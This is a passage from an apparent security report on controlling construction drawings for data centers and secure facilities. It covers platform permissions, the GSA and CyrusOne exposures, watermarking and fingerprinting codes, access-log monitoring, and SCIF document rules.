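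The general contractor often sets up and runs the platform. On the two-building campus, the matrix gives the general contractor only interface drawings for network routes, security devices and data-hall equipment. If the contractor's document manager is also the project administrator, the contractor can open all three compartments. The company should own the platform account and keep those compartments in a separate project with its own administrator. The document manager can then run the main project without seeing them. The drawbacks are that the company has to maintain a second project and more links between the two will break.

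Connected apps are less visible than administrators. A scheduling or cost program may have standing permission to read project files, and a thief who breaks into the company that makes it could use that permission without stealing a password. In 2026 the video company Vimeo was breached this way through Anodot, a vendor whose service it had connected to its own. ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* reports that Vimeo responded by revoking the vendor's access and disconnecting the integrations. An owner can disconnect unused apps and revoke their access before a breach occurs, and limit the other apps to the projects they need.

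Finally, the platform's operator holds the complete design, even if the owner has divided it among several firms. Because its servers hold drawings from many owners, the operator is a more valuable target than any single owner. However, its staff have no particular interest in one data center, and a large software company can afford better security than most builders.

### The General Services Administration case

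In April 2025, auditors found that the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the federal government's real estate, had left sensitive files open to every user of its Google Drive, including contractors. GSA Office of Inspector General's *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA’s Google Drive* (2025) lists courthouse blueprints that identified the mechanical rooms, grand jury rooms and server room; electrical drawings that showed a building's switchgear; and a site plan with ductwork requirements for rooms accredited to hold intelligence information. A data-center owner would restrict the same kinds of drawings.

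The auditors removed most building names from the public version. A Washington Post report based on internal records, carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), named the most prominent building, the White House. In March 2021, a GSA employee changed a sharing setting so that anyone at the agency could find and edit a safety survey containing blueprints of the East Wing. In December the same employee shared a similar report on the West Wing, as well as a design for blast doors at the visitor center. The records covered 15 files, nine of them marked as controlled unclassified information, the government's label for material that is sensitive but not secret. The agency's more than 11,200 staff could edit at least ten of the files.

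The Post could not establish whether any of the plans were classified. A GSA spokesman told Axios that none were (*Sensitive docs made available to entire agency under Biden, Trump*, 2025). Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, said ordinary floor plans would not be classified, but undisclosed structures, passages or security measures could be.

GSA already had most of the controls a consultant would recommend. Its rules limited sensitive building information to people with a business need to know, its guidance warned staff against sharing with the whole agency, and its annual training repeated the message. Software also scanned the drive for files with improper sharing settings. Some of the files still stayed open for about four years. IT staff closed access within days after the auditors reported the problem, but the files' owner did not answer their repeated messages.

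The auditors did not report that anyone had misused the drawings. Edit access was still a risk, even without theft, because someone could have changed a dimension or deleted a door, and a builder might later have relied on the altered copy.

Six months later the auditors found the same kind of mistake in another tool. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA's Google Groups* (2025) describes documents open to anyone with an agency email address, including one that discussed threats and possible attacks and recommended protective steps for GSA facilities. The auditors called the incidents recurring and asked management to give them more attention. In both cases they found the files early in an audit, with only limited testing.

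Google's software applied the sharing settings that GSA's employees had chosen, so a more secure platform would not have prevented this, though switching off the option to share with the whole organization might have. An owner can also check for such mistakes once a month by logging in with the account of its least trusted contractor and searching for words such as "switchgear" and "camera". This check takes a few minutes and does not depend on scanning software that might miss a file.

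### The CyrusOne breach

The files at GSA were open to insiders. In August 2026, outsiders attacked CyrusOne, a data-center operator with about 50 facilities and customers including Microsoft and Meta. ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals company data and threatens to publish it, claimed to have stolen CyrusOne's building records.

ShinyHunters posted a "final warning" on August 20 without naming the victim. On August 23 it named CyrusOne, said the company was refusing to pay $13 million, and gave it another 24 hours. TechRadar reported on August 26 that the deadline had passed, CyrusOne had not commented, and the group had not released the files. The group later published data that it said came from the company.

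The group claimed much more than outsiders have confirmed. Ransomware.live, a site that tracks extortion groups, preserved its list: 12.9 million records from Salesforce, a customer-management system, and 645 gigabytes of SharePoint data in 288,729 files and 60,513 folders. The group said that these included data-center drawings and floor plans, logs of physical keys, and audits of contractors' badges. TechRadar also lists electrical diagrams and power and cooling procedures. Together, these documents would be close to a complete set of handover records.

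The best independent account of the published data comes from Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their email address appears in a breach. It added 373,000 addresses from the CyrusOne data on October 7. Its *CyrusOne Data Breach* describes records about users, sales leads and employees, mostly business contact details, along with support tickets and "other information related to the organisation's operations".

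| Data | What ShinyHunters claimed | What Have I Been Pwned found |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 12.9 million Salesforce records, with more than 182,000 rows of customer contacts | 373,000 unique email addresses, with names, job titles and phone numbers |
| Employees | More than 8,300 rows of personal information | Employee records, with no separate count |
| Building documents | Drawings, floor plans, electrical diagrams and key logs | Not listed |
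| Other operational data | Contracts, security policies and reliability procedures | Support tickets and unspecified information on operations |

Have I Been Pwned exists to warn people about exposed personal data, so it had little reason to list drawings even if it found them. Its account supports the claim about contact data but doesn't settle the claim about building documents. The group's own figures, which come from criminals who wanted to be paid, put the average SharePoint file at about 2.2 megabytes. That fits PDFs and office documents better than large building models, though there could still be a few hundred big files among many small ones.

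The group's record makes the claims plausible but doesn't prove them. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Dutch police had arrested a suspect, and that the FBI links the group to over 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion income. In June the group had attacked American Tower, which owns telecommunications towers, and claimed 5.2 million records. Have I Been Pwned's *American Tower Data Breach* found more than 200,000 email addresses, again mostly with contact details.

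How the attackers got into CyrusOne is not public. ThaiCERT says ShinyHunters often phones employees and tricks them into giving up logins to cloud services, but no published account ties that method to this case. If the attackers did use it, the most troubling figure is the 60,000 folders, because hardly anyone needs access to that many. One or two stolen logins with rights that broad would have exposed the folders, however carefully other users' access was restricted.

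Whether or not the drawings leaked, an operator should keep contracts and floor plans in separate systems with different logins. Researchers quoted by TechRadar pointed out that the two kinds of records together amount to a list of customers laid over a map of the building. Few people read most record drawings after handover, so the operator could keep the current maintenance drawings online and move the rest to storage that no ordinary login can reach, since a technician can wait an hour for an old wiring diagram.

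### Cloud or owner-hosted storage

After a breach like this, an owner may want to keep its drawings on its own servers. The platform operator then no longer holds the full set, and the owner's staff become the administrators. The owner can also disconnect the server from the internet. ProjectWise has long been available both as software that customers run themselves and as a service that Bentley hosts, so an owner can host its own drawings and still use construction software.

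But the owner then has to do the operator's security work, and many would do it worse. Cyber Management Alliance's *Major Cyber Attacks, Data Breaches, Ransomware Attacks in August 2026* describes an attacker who entered an organization's network through a remote-access account with no second login check, then stole data from its file shares. A construction project would need dozens of remote-access accounts for outside designers and trades. In the same month, another criminal group claimed to have taken 89 gigabytes of data from Shell, including engineering drawings and facility reports, and Shell was investigating. The claim does not show where Shell kept the files, and neither case shows whether cloud or owner-hosted systems leak more often. Data-center operators may not be unusually good at security. Paganini (2019), in *CyrusOne, one of the major US data center provider, hit by ransomware*,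 reported an earlier attack after which CyrusOne had to help customers restore lost data from backups.

An owner with its own server can install the design programs on it and let outside firms use them through a remote desktop, which sends a picture of the screen instead of the file. This advantage matters more than the server's location. An engineer can link and edit models, which ordinary view-only permission does not allow, without holding a copy. Some cloud services can do the same. The engineer can still photograph the screen, and detailed models may respond slowly over a poor connection. Remote desktops also need powerful graphics servers and extra software licenses, so an owner is unlikely to provide them for every painter and ceiling installer.

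When several builders form a joint venture, they have to decide whose system to use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and large contractors wrote guidance for such projects. Computer Weekly's *NCSC shares cyber guidance for large infrastructure builds* reports that the guidance recommends the partners agree on one information security strategy and name the staff who will assess each risk. Construction Management's *GCHQ sets out cyber security protocols for construction JVs* notes that the advice is voluntary. If the partners ignore it, each may end up keeping a full set of drawings on its own platform.

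A split arrangement suits the two-building campus best. General and restricted documents can stay on a commercial platform, because many firms need them daily and the convenience is worth the risk. The camera plans, fiber routes and federated model can go on a company-controlled server, with remote desktops for the few people who work on them. The one-line diagram is harder to place because the electrical trade has to carry it to the switchgear. The company could keep the master on its own server and give the trade a numbered paper copy of the part it is installing that week.

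## Tracing leaks with watermarks and access logs

Permissions and encryption do not control what an authorized recipient does with a readable copy of a drawing. In *GlyphShield*, Sun, Lu and colleagues point out that encryption does not stop anyone from printing, photographing or taking a screenshot of a document.

An owner can still try to find out whose copy leaked. A forensic watermark is a mark, often hidden, that differs in each recipient's copy. An access log is a platform's record of who opened or downloaded which file. Both help identify the source of a leak, but neither directly prevents one.

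Watermarks may also deter leaks. Shaw and Boneh (1994), in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, argued that the threat of detection will discourage users from releasing copies. That is plausible for an estimator who could lose a job or a cabling firm that hopes for the next contract. A foreign intelligence service has much less to fear, and a thief with a stolen login has almost nothing to fear, because the mark names the login's owner. Investigators also need a leaked copy to trace a leak by its watermark. They have one when extortionists publish drawings, but not when a saboteur studies a drawing in private.

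### Visible stamps

The simplest mark is a line of text, such as "Issued to North Electric, copy 14, March 3", that software adds to each sheet when someone downloads it. Anyone can read it without special equipment. It survives printing and conversion to another file type, but not redrawing. A photo of the sheet will also show it if the stamped part is in the frame. Repeating the stamp in pale gray across the page makes that more likely but can make dimensions harder to read, so the best place for it is in the clear areas between details.

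Visible stamps are useful mainly as reminders, because people see them every time they open the drawing. They are poor evidence, since anyone who can edit a PDF could put another firm's name in the stamp.

### Hidden marks in the page image

A hidden mark is harder to remove or forge because recipients do not know where it is. Some older methods adjust the spacing between words or lines, and others change pixels in the letters. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on document watermarks, explains that spacing holds little data and that printing and scanning easily disturb pixels. Other methods reword the text, which the paper describes as generally unacceptable for contracts and confidential files. Rewording would be worse on a construction drawing, where somebody may build from the altered note.

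*TRACE* proposes marking documents by changing the shapes of letters. The software reduces each letter to a skeleton of strokes, then picks the end of one stroke and a reference point elsewhere in the letter. Each letter carries one bit, which is 0 if the two points are close together along a chosen axis and 1 if they are farther apart than a set threshold. Where a letter has the wrong value, an image-generating model moves the end of the stroke slightly. To read the mark, the software measures the distance between the same two points in a scan or photograph, which does not require the original document.

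In tests on documents in the Calibri typeface, the software correctly read every bit from screenshots, 99.05 percent from printed and scanned pages, and 98.75 percent from photographs of printed pages. It was less accurate with smaller text and other typefaces. With 12-point Times New Roman, for example, it correctly read 90 percent of the bits from photographs. With 12-point Calibri, accuracy stayed above 90 percent at distances of 20 to 60 centimeters and above 80 percent at camera angles up to 60 degrees.

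Engineering drawings would probably give worse results. The lettering in their notes is often about 2.5 millimeters high, roughly 10-point type, which is smaller than anything in the test. A large sheet is also 84 centimeters wide, so a photographer would normally stand more than 60 centimeters away to capture all of it. If someone retypes the notes, the copy won't contain the marks.

When people view drawings without downloading them, the watermark can go on the screen. *ScreenMark* (2024) describes a method that marks whatever the screen displays and keeps working as the picture changes. This would suit the remote desktops that the company in the earlier example uses for its camera plans and fiber routes. If the mark encodes the user's session, a photograph of the screen could be traced to that session. However, *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026)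 warns that attackers can combine photographs of several screens with consistent marks to expose the pattern. It proposes varying the pattern from screen to screen while keeping the hidden message the same.

### Marks in coordinates and model data

Many trades need a computer-aided design (CAD) file they can measure from, not a page image. A CAD file stores lines as coordinates, and software can hide a mark by changing the coordinates very slightly. *DeepMorph* (2020) does this within limits the designer sets, such as letting the ends of a line move up to two units from their normal position. An owner could let decorative hatching move while keeping every bolt hole in place. The system handled only black-and-white drawings made from a few basic shapes.

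*Precision Controllable Reversible Watermarking Algorithm for Oblique Photography 3D Models* hides the watermark in the decimal places of the distance between two points. If the distance is 4.56789 meters and the watermark's next digit is 1, the software can insert that digit after the third decimal place to get 4.567189. One point moves by 0.7 millimeters, and the owner can later remove the digit to restore the exact position. But the digit is lost if a program rounds coordinates to the nearest millimeter when it saves or converts the file. *Zero-Watermarking for Vector Maps Combining Spatial and Frequency Domain* describes vulnerability to lost precision as a general problem with watermarks that directly alter coordinates.

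A sturdier method spreads the mark over the whole drawing. *Vector map watermarking utilizing the ratio invariance of hybrid domain* (2024) reports tests on digital maps, which store lines much as CAD drawings do. The software calculates two summary values from the points that define the map's shapes. The ratio of these values stays the same when someone moves, rotates or enlarges the entire map. The software writes a bit by multiplying the ratio by one million and adjusting the result to a value that stands for 0 or 1. It reads the bit by recalculating the ratio, without needing the original map.

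The researchers scored the recovered mark by its similarity to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. After combined moving, rotating and scaling, their method scored 1, while three rival methods scored below 0.6. Their method also scored 1 after cropping and simplification. No coordinate moved by more than 0.00392 units, which the paper describes as a millimeter-level error. A few millimeters could matter a great deal for factory-made pipe modules that have to bolt together on site, though they hardly matter on a road map or for most walls.

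Moving a drawing's points slightly to embed a watermark can also damage the drawing in ways its dimensions do not show. *Topology-preserving watermarking of vector graphics* (Huber, Held and colleagues, 2014) warns that moving points can make a shape cross itself, which it calls "undesirable or even disastrous" for many uses. The paper's framework is designed to avoid such changes. On a data-center project, the owner should run clash detection on both the original and the marked copy.

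A watermark made by shifting coordinates in a CAD file is unlikely to survive printing. A 4-millimeter shift in the building becomes 0.04 millimeters on a 1:100 drawing, about the width of one dot from an ordinary office printer. A CAD file that someone may print therefore needs a second watermark in its lettering.

Building models offer more places to hide a mark because they contain text as well as shapes. *BIM (Building Information Modeling) data robust watermarking method and device and medium*, a patent by Hu, Xu and colleagues, describes a method that divides a model's elements into those that can move slightly and those that cannot. The software finds the center of a box around each element and uses the center's position to decide which bit of the mark that element will carry. It then shifts the movable elements and adds invisible characters to the text properties of the fixed ones.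 A fixed column's name, for example, would look the same on screen but contain extra characters that software can detect. Hu and colleagues say the mark can survive when a model's shapes are separated from its data, which often happens when people transfer models to mapping software.

Whether a watermark survives also depends on the file type. Zhou, Zhu and Ren (2023), in *Robust Watermarking Algorithm for Building Information Modeling*, note that existing robust methods mainly focus on exchange formats. Designers mostly work in their own programs' formats, so an owner has to test whether a mark survives export to an exchange format. A mark stored in a property will disappear if the export omits that property.

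Some techniques called watermarking cannot trace a leak. *Zero watermarking algorithm for BIM data* describes a method that calculates an identifying code from a model's existing features and leaves the model unchanged. The code can help an owner prove that a leaked model is theirs, but it can't show who leaked it because every recipient has the same file.

The table shows what each type of mark is likely to survive. The entries for hidden lettering are based on the *TRACE* tests, and several of the others are inferences from how the marks work.

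| Mark | Printing | Photographing | Format conversion | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible stamp | Yes | Yes, if it is in the picture | Usually | No |
| Letter shapes | Usually | Usually, at close range | Yes as an image, no as plain text | No |
| Coordinates | Unlikely | Unlikely | Depends on rounding and the method | No |
| Invisible characters in properties | No | No | Only if the export keeps them | No |

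Marked models also complicate coordination. If the cooling contractor's copy is marked by shifting pipes a millimeter, the software may treat each shift as an edit when the contractor sends the model back. The owner therefore has to remove the marks, or set the software to ignore differences that small, before merging the models.

### When recipients compare copies

A short serial number is enough to trace a leaker who acts alone. Nine bits give 512 different numbers, enough for 400 recipients. But as Shaw and Boneh pointed out, two recipients can collude by comparing their copies. The differences show them where some of the marks are, and they can then combine parts of both copies into one that matches neither serial number.

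To trace such a copy, the owner needs some part of the mark that the colluders could not change. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (Nuida, 2010) formally states Boneh and Shaw's marking assumption that wherever all the colluders' copies carry the same bit, the leaked copy carries that bit too. The colluders cannot alter these shared bits because they have no way to locate them.

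Suppose three colluders have the marks 10110, 10011 and 11010. All three have a 1 in the first and fourth positions, so the leaked copy will also have a 1 in both. They can see that their copies differ in the other three positions and may choose either value there. A recipient whose mark starts with 0 could not have made the leaked copy alone. With only five bits, many innocent recipients would still fit, but a much longer mark can narrow the list to the people responsible. A set of marks designed for this purpose is called a fingerprinting code.

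The assumption that unnoticed marks survive is reasonable when colluders copy and combine files. It fails when someone redraws the sheet, because redrawing can destroy those marks. Nuida says a separate technique can make a code tolerate a limited number of erased bits, but it could not recover a mark from a drawing redrawn from scratch.

### The Tardos code

The mathematician Gábor Tardos introduced the best-known fingerprinting code in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). It uses random marks, and he proved that no code could be shorter by more than a constant factor, for reasonable error rates. The owner first chooses a secret probability, *p*, for each position in the mark. Most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The owner then draws each recipient's bit at random, so if *p* is 0.1 at some position, about one recipient in ten has a 1 there.

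When a leaked copy turns up, the owner scores every recipient, counting only the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. At each of these positions, a recipient who also has a 1 gains √((1−*p*)/*p*) points, and a recipient who has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1−*p*)) points. If *p* is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts one third of a point. A match is therefore much stronger evidence where 1s are rare.

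An innocent recipient's score averages zero, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining 3 points balances a nine-in-ten chance of losing a third of a point. The colluders' scores tend to rise because the leaked copy's bits came from their marks. The owner accuses anyone whose score passes a fixed threshold.

The original length of the code, in bits, is

100 · *c*² · ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉

where *c* is the number of colluders the code must withstand, *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent person, ln is the natural logarithm, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

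Suppose an owner has 400 recipients, wants to withstand three colluders, and accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent. Dividing 0.001 by 400 gives an *ε* of 0.0000025 for each person. The natural logarithm of 1/*ε* is about 12.9, which rounds up to 13. The code therefore needs 100 × 9 × 13 = 11,700 bits, and the accusation threshold, 20 · *c* · ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉, is 780 points.

*Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, and *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes* (2011) both give this formula for the original code. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues add that Tardos proved it for seven or more colluders, so the 11,700 bits for three colluders are an illustration, not a guarantee. For seven colluders, the formula gives 63,700 bits.

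Later researchers found that Tardos's code could be much shorter. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, replaced the arbitrary constants in his proof with better ones and cut the length by a factor of about four. Škorić and colleagues cut the original length by a factor of about five, partly by treating the scores as normally distributed. They also let the owner set the chance of missing every colluder separately from the chance of accusing an innocent person. In the original code, missing every colluder is much less likely than accusing an innocent person, although most owners would rather miss a leaker than accuse the wrong firm.

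*Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reports that, for large groups of colluders, the constant in the formula had fallen from 100 to about 4.93 and could not go below 2. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) describes improved decoders that reach this limit. Nuida designed a code for at most three colluders. It combines scores with a search for every trio of recipients who could together have produced the leaked mark.

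| Version | Approximate bits for 400 recipients and 3 colluders | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original | 11,700 | Proved for seven or more colluders |
| Blayer and Tassa | 2,900 | Original length divided by four |
| Škorić and colleagues | 2,300 | Original length divided by five; relies on an approximation |
| Constant of 4.93 | 570 | Holds for large groups, so only a rough guide here |
| Nuida | 183 | Proved for up to three colluders |

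The figure of 183 comes from applying Nuida's formula to this example, with a 1-in-1,000 limit on the combined chance of accusing an innocent person or missing all the colluders. One of Nuida's own examples uses 349 bits for a million users at the same error rate, so adding recipients requires surprisingly few extra bits.

Planning for only three colluders seems sensible on a construction project. Nuida argues that a large conspiracy is hard to keep secret when the distributor knows the users, as with confidential documents inside a company. But three employees of the same electrical contractor could easily compare their separately marked copies. The owner can add a second code that identifies only the firm. Because this code is the same in all three copies, comparing them would not reveal it.

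### Whether a drawing has room for the code

Škorić and colleagues say that a typical watermarking system can reliably extract about seven bits per minute of video. At that rate, the original 11,700-bit code would need almost 28 hours of video, far more than a feature film. An owner would need to know whether a drawing can hold more data than a film.

If a sheet has 1,500 letters and each carries one bit, as in *TRACE*, the original code would need eight sheets. The owner could not trace a leak of only one or two of them with the same confidence. Nuida's code would fit on one sheet with plenty of space left over.

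Correcting reading errors uses some of this space. *TRACE* reports an error rate of about 4 percent of bits in photographs of 12-point Arial, which would mean about eight errors in 183 bits. If the owner repeats each bit in three letters and takes the majority value, the expected number of errors falls to about one, as long as the errors are independent. This requires 549 letters. The sheet still has enough, but a one-line diagram with only 300 short labels would not.

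Building models have more room for a watermark, but perhaps not as much as their size suggests. The drainage extract that Zhang and colleagues made from the Kunming airport model had 6,878 physical components. At one bit per component, it could not hold the original Tardos code. If each bit were repeated across ten components so that the mark survived some deletions, the extract would hold 687 bits, enough for Nuida's code but not for the versions by Blayer and Tassa or Škorić and colleagues.

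Scoring is quick. For 400 recipients and 11,700 bits, the owner's software makes at most 4.68 million small additions. Administration takes more effort, because at every revision the owner has to create a separate copy of each drawing for each recipient and keep a register of which mark went to whom. The owner must keep this register secret and preserve it for as long as the drawings are sensitive.

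Even a perfectly read watermark shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. A thief may have stolen the recipient's laptop, or an employee may have left a print in a site office. The owner's staff can also generate copies with any recipient's mark, so a dishonest administrator could frame a contractor. Having one person issue the copies and another hold the register would make this harder, and would make the evidence more convincing if the contractor disputed it.

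### What access logs record

An owner can use an access log without having a leaked copy. A useful entry records the account, the file and version, the time, the network address and the action, such as viewing, downloading, sharing or changing a permission. If a drawing leaks, the owner can list everyone who opened that version. If an administrator discovers that a folder was open to the wrong firm, the log can show whether anyone from that firm looked inside.

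Tracing a leak through access logs depends on how long the owner keeps them. Some of the files in the General Services Administration case were open to the whole agency for about four years, so a log that went back only six months could not have shown who opened them in the first three years. Storing a copy of the log outside the platform also helps, because an administrator who misuses drawings may be able to delete the original.

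The log records the download but not whether the recipient then printed the drawing, emailed it, copied it to a personal drive or lent the tablet to a colleague. It normally has no record of someone photographing the screen either. If three people share a login, the log shows one person. The log can also overstate access, since an automatic synchronization program may download 500 files that nobody reads.

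Connected apps and AI assistants are newer routes to the same files and need particular attention in access logs. When a connected app reads drawings, the log should name the app and the user who authorized it. When an AI assistant answers a question, the log should list the files it used, because a single answer could contain details from dozens of drawings that the user never opened.

Monitoring software looks for unusual bulk access by comparing each account's activity with its own history and with the activity of people in similar jobs. A site electrician who usually opens 15 drawings a day but downloads 600 one Sunday would stand out in both comparisons. So would the theft of 60,513 folders that the criminals claimed in the CyrusOne case, which would average about 2,000 folders a day even if it took a month.

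Less extreme cases are ambiguous. When the engineer issues a revised set, the whole electrical crew may download several hundred drawings in a morning, so the software should account for the revision schedule. Daily limits also miss slow collection. An account that downloads 20 files on each of 250 working days collects 5,000 in a year without an unusual daily total. The owner should track each account's total downloads over the whole project and the number of compartments those files come from.

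### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 2,000 people use the platform and one of them is collecting drawings to leak. The monitoring software has a 90 percent chance of flagging that person and a 1 percent chance of flagging any innocent user. On average, it will produce 0.9 true alerts and about 20 false ones from the 1,999 innocent users, so only about 4 percent of alerts will be true.

The cause is the low base rate, meaning that few users are leakers. If nobody is leaking, which may well be usual, every alert is false. If the software reruns the test each week, it will produce about 1,000 false alerts a year. An investigator who spends half an hour on each would need about 500 hours, and would be tempted to close them without looking properly.

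A lower false-alarm rate helps more than better detection. Even if the software caught every leaker, only about 5 percent of alerts would be true. If it instead flagged only 0.1 percent of innocent users, there would be about two false alerts, and 31 percent of alerts would be true. Without changing the software, the owner can also add a second test, such as whether the user opened drawings for buildings where they have no work. If this test catches 80 percent of leakers and flags 5 percent of innocent users, about 42 percent of the people flagged by both tests will be leakers. This assumes the tests are independent, which they may not be. For example, an innocent user who takes over a colleague's work at short notice could be flagged by both.

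Watermarks and logs work much better together. Suppose a leaked drawing carries the watermark of a firm with ten users, one of whom is the leaker. The same software produces on average 0.9 true alerts and 0.09 false ones, so about 91 percent of alerts within that firm are true. The improvement comes from the watermark, which reduces the number of innocent people the software could flag from 1,999 to nine.

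Until there is other evidence, the first response to an alert should cause an innocent person very little trouble. The owner might ask the trade's manager whether the downloads match that week's work, and pause further bulk downloads in the meantime. Locking out 20 innocent people each week would delay construction and encourage crews to keep private copies in case it happened again. In some countries, the owner will have to tell users about the monitoring or consult their representatives.

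### Getting the copies back

Contracts for sensitive projects can require each firm to return or destroy its drawings when the work ends. Paper copies are easier to account for than digital files. If the owner issued 40 numbered prints and gets 38 back, the register shows who had the missing two, although someone could have photocopied the other 38 before returning them.

Electronic files have usually been copied to several places. A drawing sent to one engineer may also be in a mailbox, a synchronized folder, a phone, a subcontractor's system and the firm's nightly backups. The firm can delete the copies it knows about and sign a certificate saying so. An auditor can check a particular laptop or server but cannot prove that no other copy exists. Returning a file proves even less, because the firm still has its copy after sending the file back.

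Destroying every copy may also conflict with other duties. An engineer might need the calculations and issued drawings to defend a claim years later, and an insurer or regulator may require the firm to keep them. The contract should say which records the firm may retain, for how long and where. Encrypted storage with a short list of named users is safer than a promise of total deletion that the firm cannot keep. For backups, a realistic requirement is usually that the firm lets them expire on schedule and does not restore the drawings in the meantime.

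The timing of returns and deletions is easier to control. A cabling firm that leaves in March should return its prints and delete its files that month, while its staff still remember where they put them and the owner may still owe it a final payment. Losing bidders should do the same as soon as the owner awards the contract. The owner should keep the watermark register long after firms certify that they have destroyed their copies, because a drawing that leaks five years later may carry the mark of one of those firms.

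## Government rules for drawings of secure buildings

Commercial owners set their own rules on drawings and can relax them when a project runs late. Builders of secure government facilities have less freedom. The best-documented of these facilities is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building where US officials may store and discuss intelligence that needs special handling. A SCIF can be a room on an ordinary office floor, so a commercial data center that serves an intelligence agency could contain one.

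### Who decides on a SCIF's drawings

The organization that needs the SCIF appoints a site security manager, who is responsible for security from planning through construction. The manager writes a construction security plan. An accrediting official approves the plan and later decides whether the finished space may hold intelligence. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by designers at the engineering company AECOM, lists 17 headings for the plan. One is the control of plans and documents, and others cover construction workers, materials and adjacent spaces.

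The manager and the official work for neither the construction contractor nor the Navy's construction agency, and their pay does not come out of the project's budget, according to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, a training course for Navy engineers (Lynch and Heup, 2024). This avoids the conflict of interest that an architect would have as a private project's security manager. But the manager and the official also have less reason to avoid causing delays, because they don't pay for them.

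The accrediting official can also refuse to accredit a SCIF, a power that ISO 19650-5 leaves with the owner's own management. Without accreditation, the SCIF cannot be used for its purpose, however well the contractor built it, so the project team has a strong reason to follow the document rules even when they are inconvenient.

### What the clauses require

The detailed rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). For military projects, the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), usually known as UFC 4-010-05, explains how to apply them. The table summarizes the clauses that affect drawings.

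| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Specification, chapter 2.A | The project should coordinate security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. |
| Specification, chapter 3.A | The official reviews and approves the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before construction starts. |
| Specification, chapter 3.B | The official must approve the construction security plan before the award of the construction contract. Everyone must handle construction plans and related documents as it directs. |
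| Specification, chapter 7.A | The official decides how to restrict alarm drawings, installation instructions and specifications, and the construction security plan records the decision. |
| Specification, chapter 7.B | Storage devices that hold details of the alarm equipment need a level of protection approved by the official. |
| UFC 4-010-05, section 1-16 | Planning and construction documents must not identify the location of a SCIF. |
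| UFC 4-010-05, section 4-2 | Nobody may send or post plans identified as showing a SCIF on unprotected systems without encryption. |

Like ISO, the specification names the people who decide which trade may hold which drawing and leaves the decision to them. The site security manager has to write those decisions into the construction security plan, and a vague plan would give a contractor little to follow.

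The specification requires approval of the plan only before the construction contract is awarded, but designers and bidders need drawings earlier, which may leave a gap when drawings are shared without an approved plan. The specification recommends involving the official before design begins but does not require it. The Department of Defense narrows the gap by having the manager prepare a preliminary construction security plan during the planning phase. That plan would close the gap only if it covered bidders as well as the eventual builder.

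The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also applies the security standards wherever a facility is made, including to containers and modules prefabricated in factories. It warns that manufacturers' claims to build to SCIF standards may be inaccurate. A private owner that buys factory-built power and cooling modules would do well to apply its own security rules at the factory too. Otherwise, the factory could hold detailed drawings without the protection the owner gives them on site.

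The center revised its clause on alarm documents in 2015 to restrict the distribution of installation plans. The current clause is broad enough to cover manuals and specifications as well as drawings. A separate clause on storage devices covers copies on the laptops or drives that technicians use for maintenance. Commercial data centers have the same problem, because a contractor who returns every drawing may still have the camera system's settings on a service laptop.

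The people who install the alarms face tighter limits than the general trades. Inside the United States, general construction crews can include citizens, permanent residents and certain other protected people, and the accrediting official can approve precautions for anyone else. Only US citizens working for US companies may install and test the alarms, and the Department of Defense notes that military rules also require a trustworthiness check. Alarm installation resembles the late fit-out of a data center by specialists. A private owner can copy the small crew and the background checks, but should get legal advice before copying the citizenship rule, because US law generally bars employers from choosing staff by citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

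**Room names and locations.** The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012, last amended in 2020) treats a SCIF's full address and its identity as at least controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning sensitive but not secret. UFC 4-010-05 therefore tells designers to leave the word "SCIF" off their drawings. With the site security manager's approval, they can use a label such as "Restricted Area" or "Controlled Space".

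Such labels hide the kind of room but still show that it is important. A thief looking through a floor plan would probably notice a "Restricted Area" first. A neutral room code would reveal less. The military labels do let a builder see at once which rooms need special care.

**Combinations of facts.** The SCIF rules handle aggregation more precisely than most commercial schemes. One example concerns TEMPEST, the government's term for preventing electronic equipment from leaking information through stray signals. Under the military rules, a list of a facility's TEMPEST weaknesses or recommended countermeasures is classified at least Confidential if it is linked to a physical location, but unclassified if it carries only the SCIF's identification number and nobody can connect it to the location. Similarly, under the technical specification, threat levels normally keep their classification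 when a document links them to a country or city.

A data-center owner could use the same method for its list of equipment without a backup. The engineers' report would identify each machine by a neutral number, and a separate list would match the numbers to rooms. Anyone who stole only the report would learn that machine 31 has no backup but not where to find it. The method fails if the number also appears on the floor plan or on a label on the machine.

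The separation of information into compartments largely ends when the project applies for accreditation. Under UFC 4-010-05, the team assembles a package containing the site plan, floor and ceiling plans, wall sections, door schedules, and mechanical and electrical plans. The package also includes one-line diagrams for power, telecommunications and electronic security, wiring details for doors, and record drawings of the finished work. The site security manager or other approved staff may photograph walls before they are closed, recording details that visitors to the finished building could not see.

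The package is probably a better target than any single trade's drawings. But the official could not approve the facility without knowing how its parts fit together, and the government accepts having this much information in one package because its own security staff hold the documents. An owner whose insurer or customer wants a similar package can let them read it in a supervised room instead of sending a copy.

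### Which versions apply in late 2026

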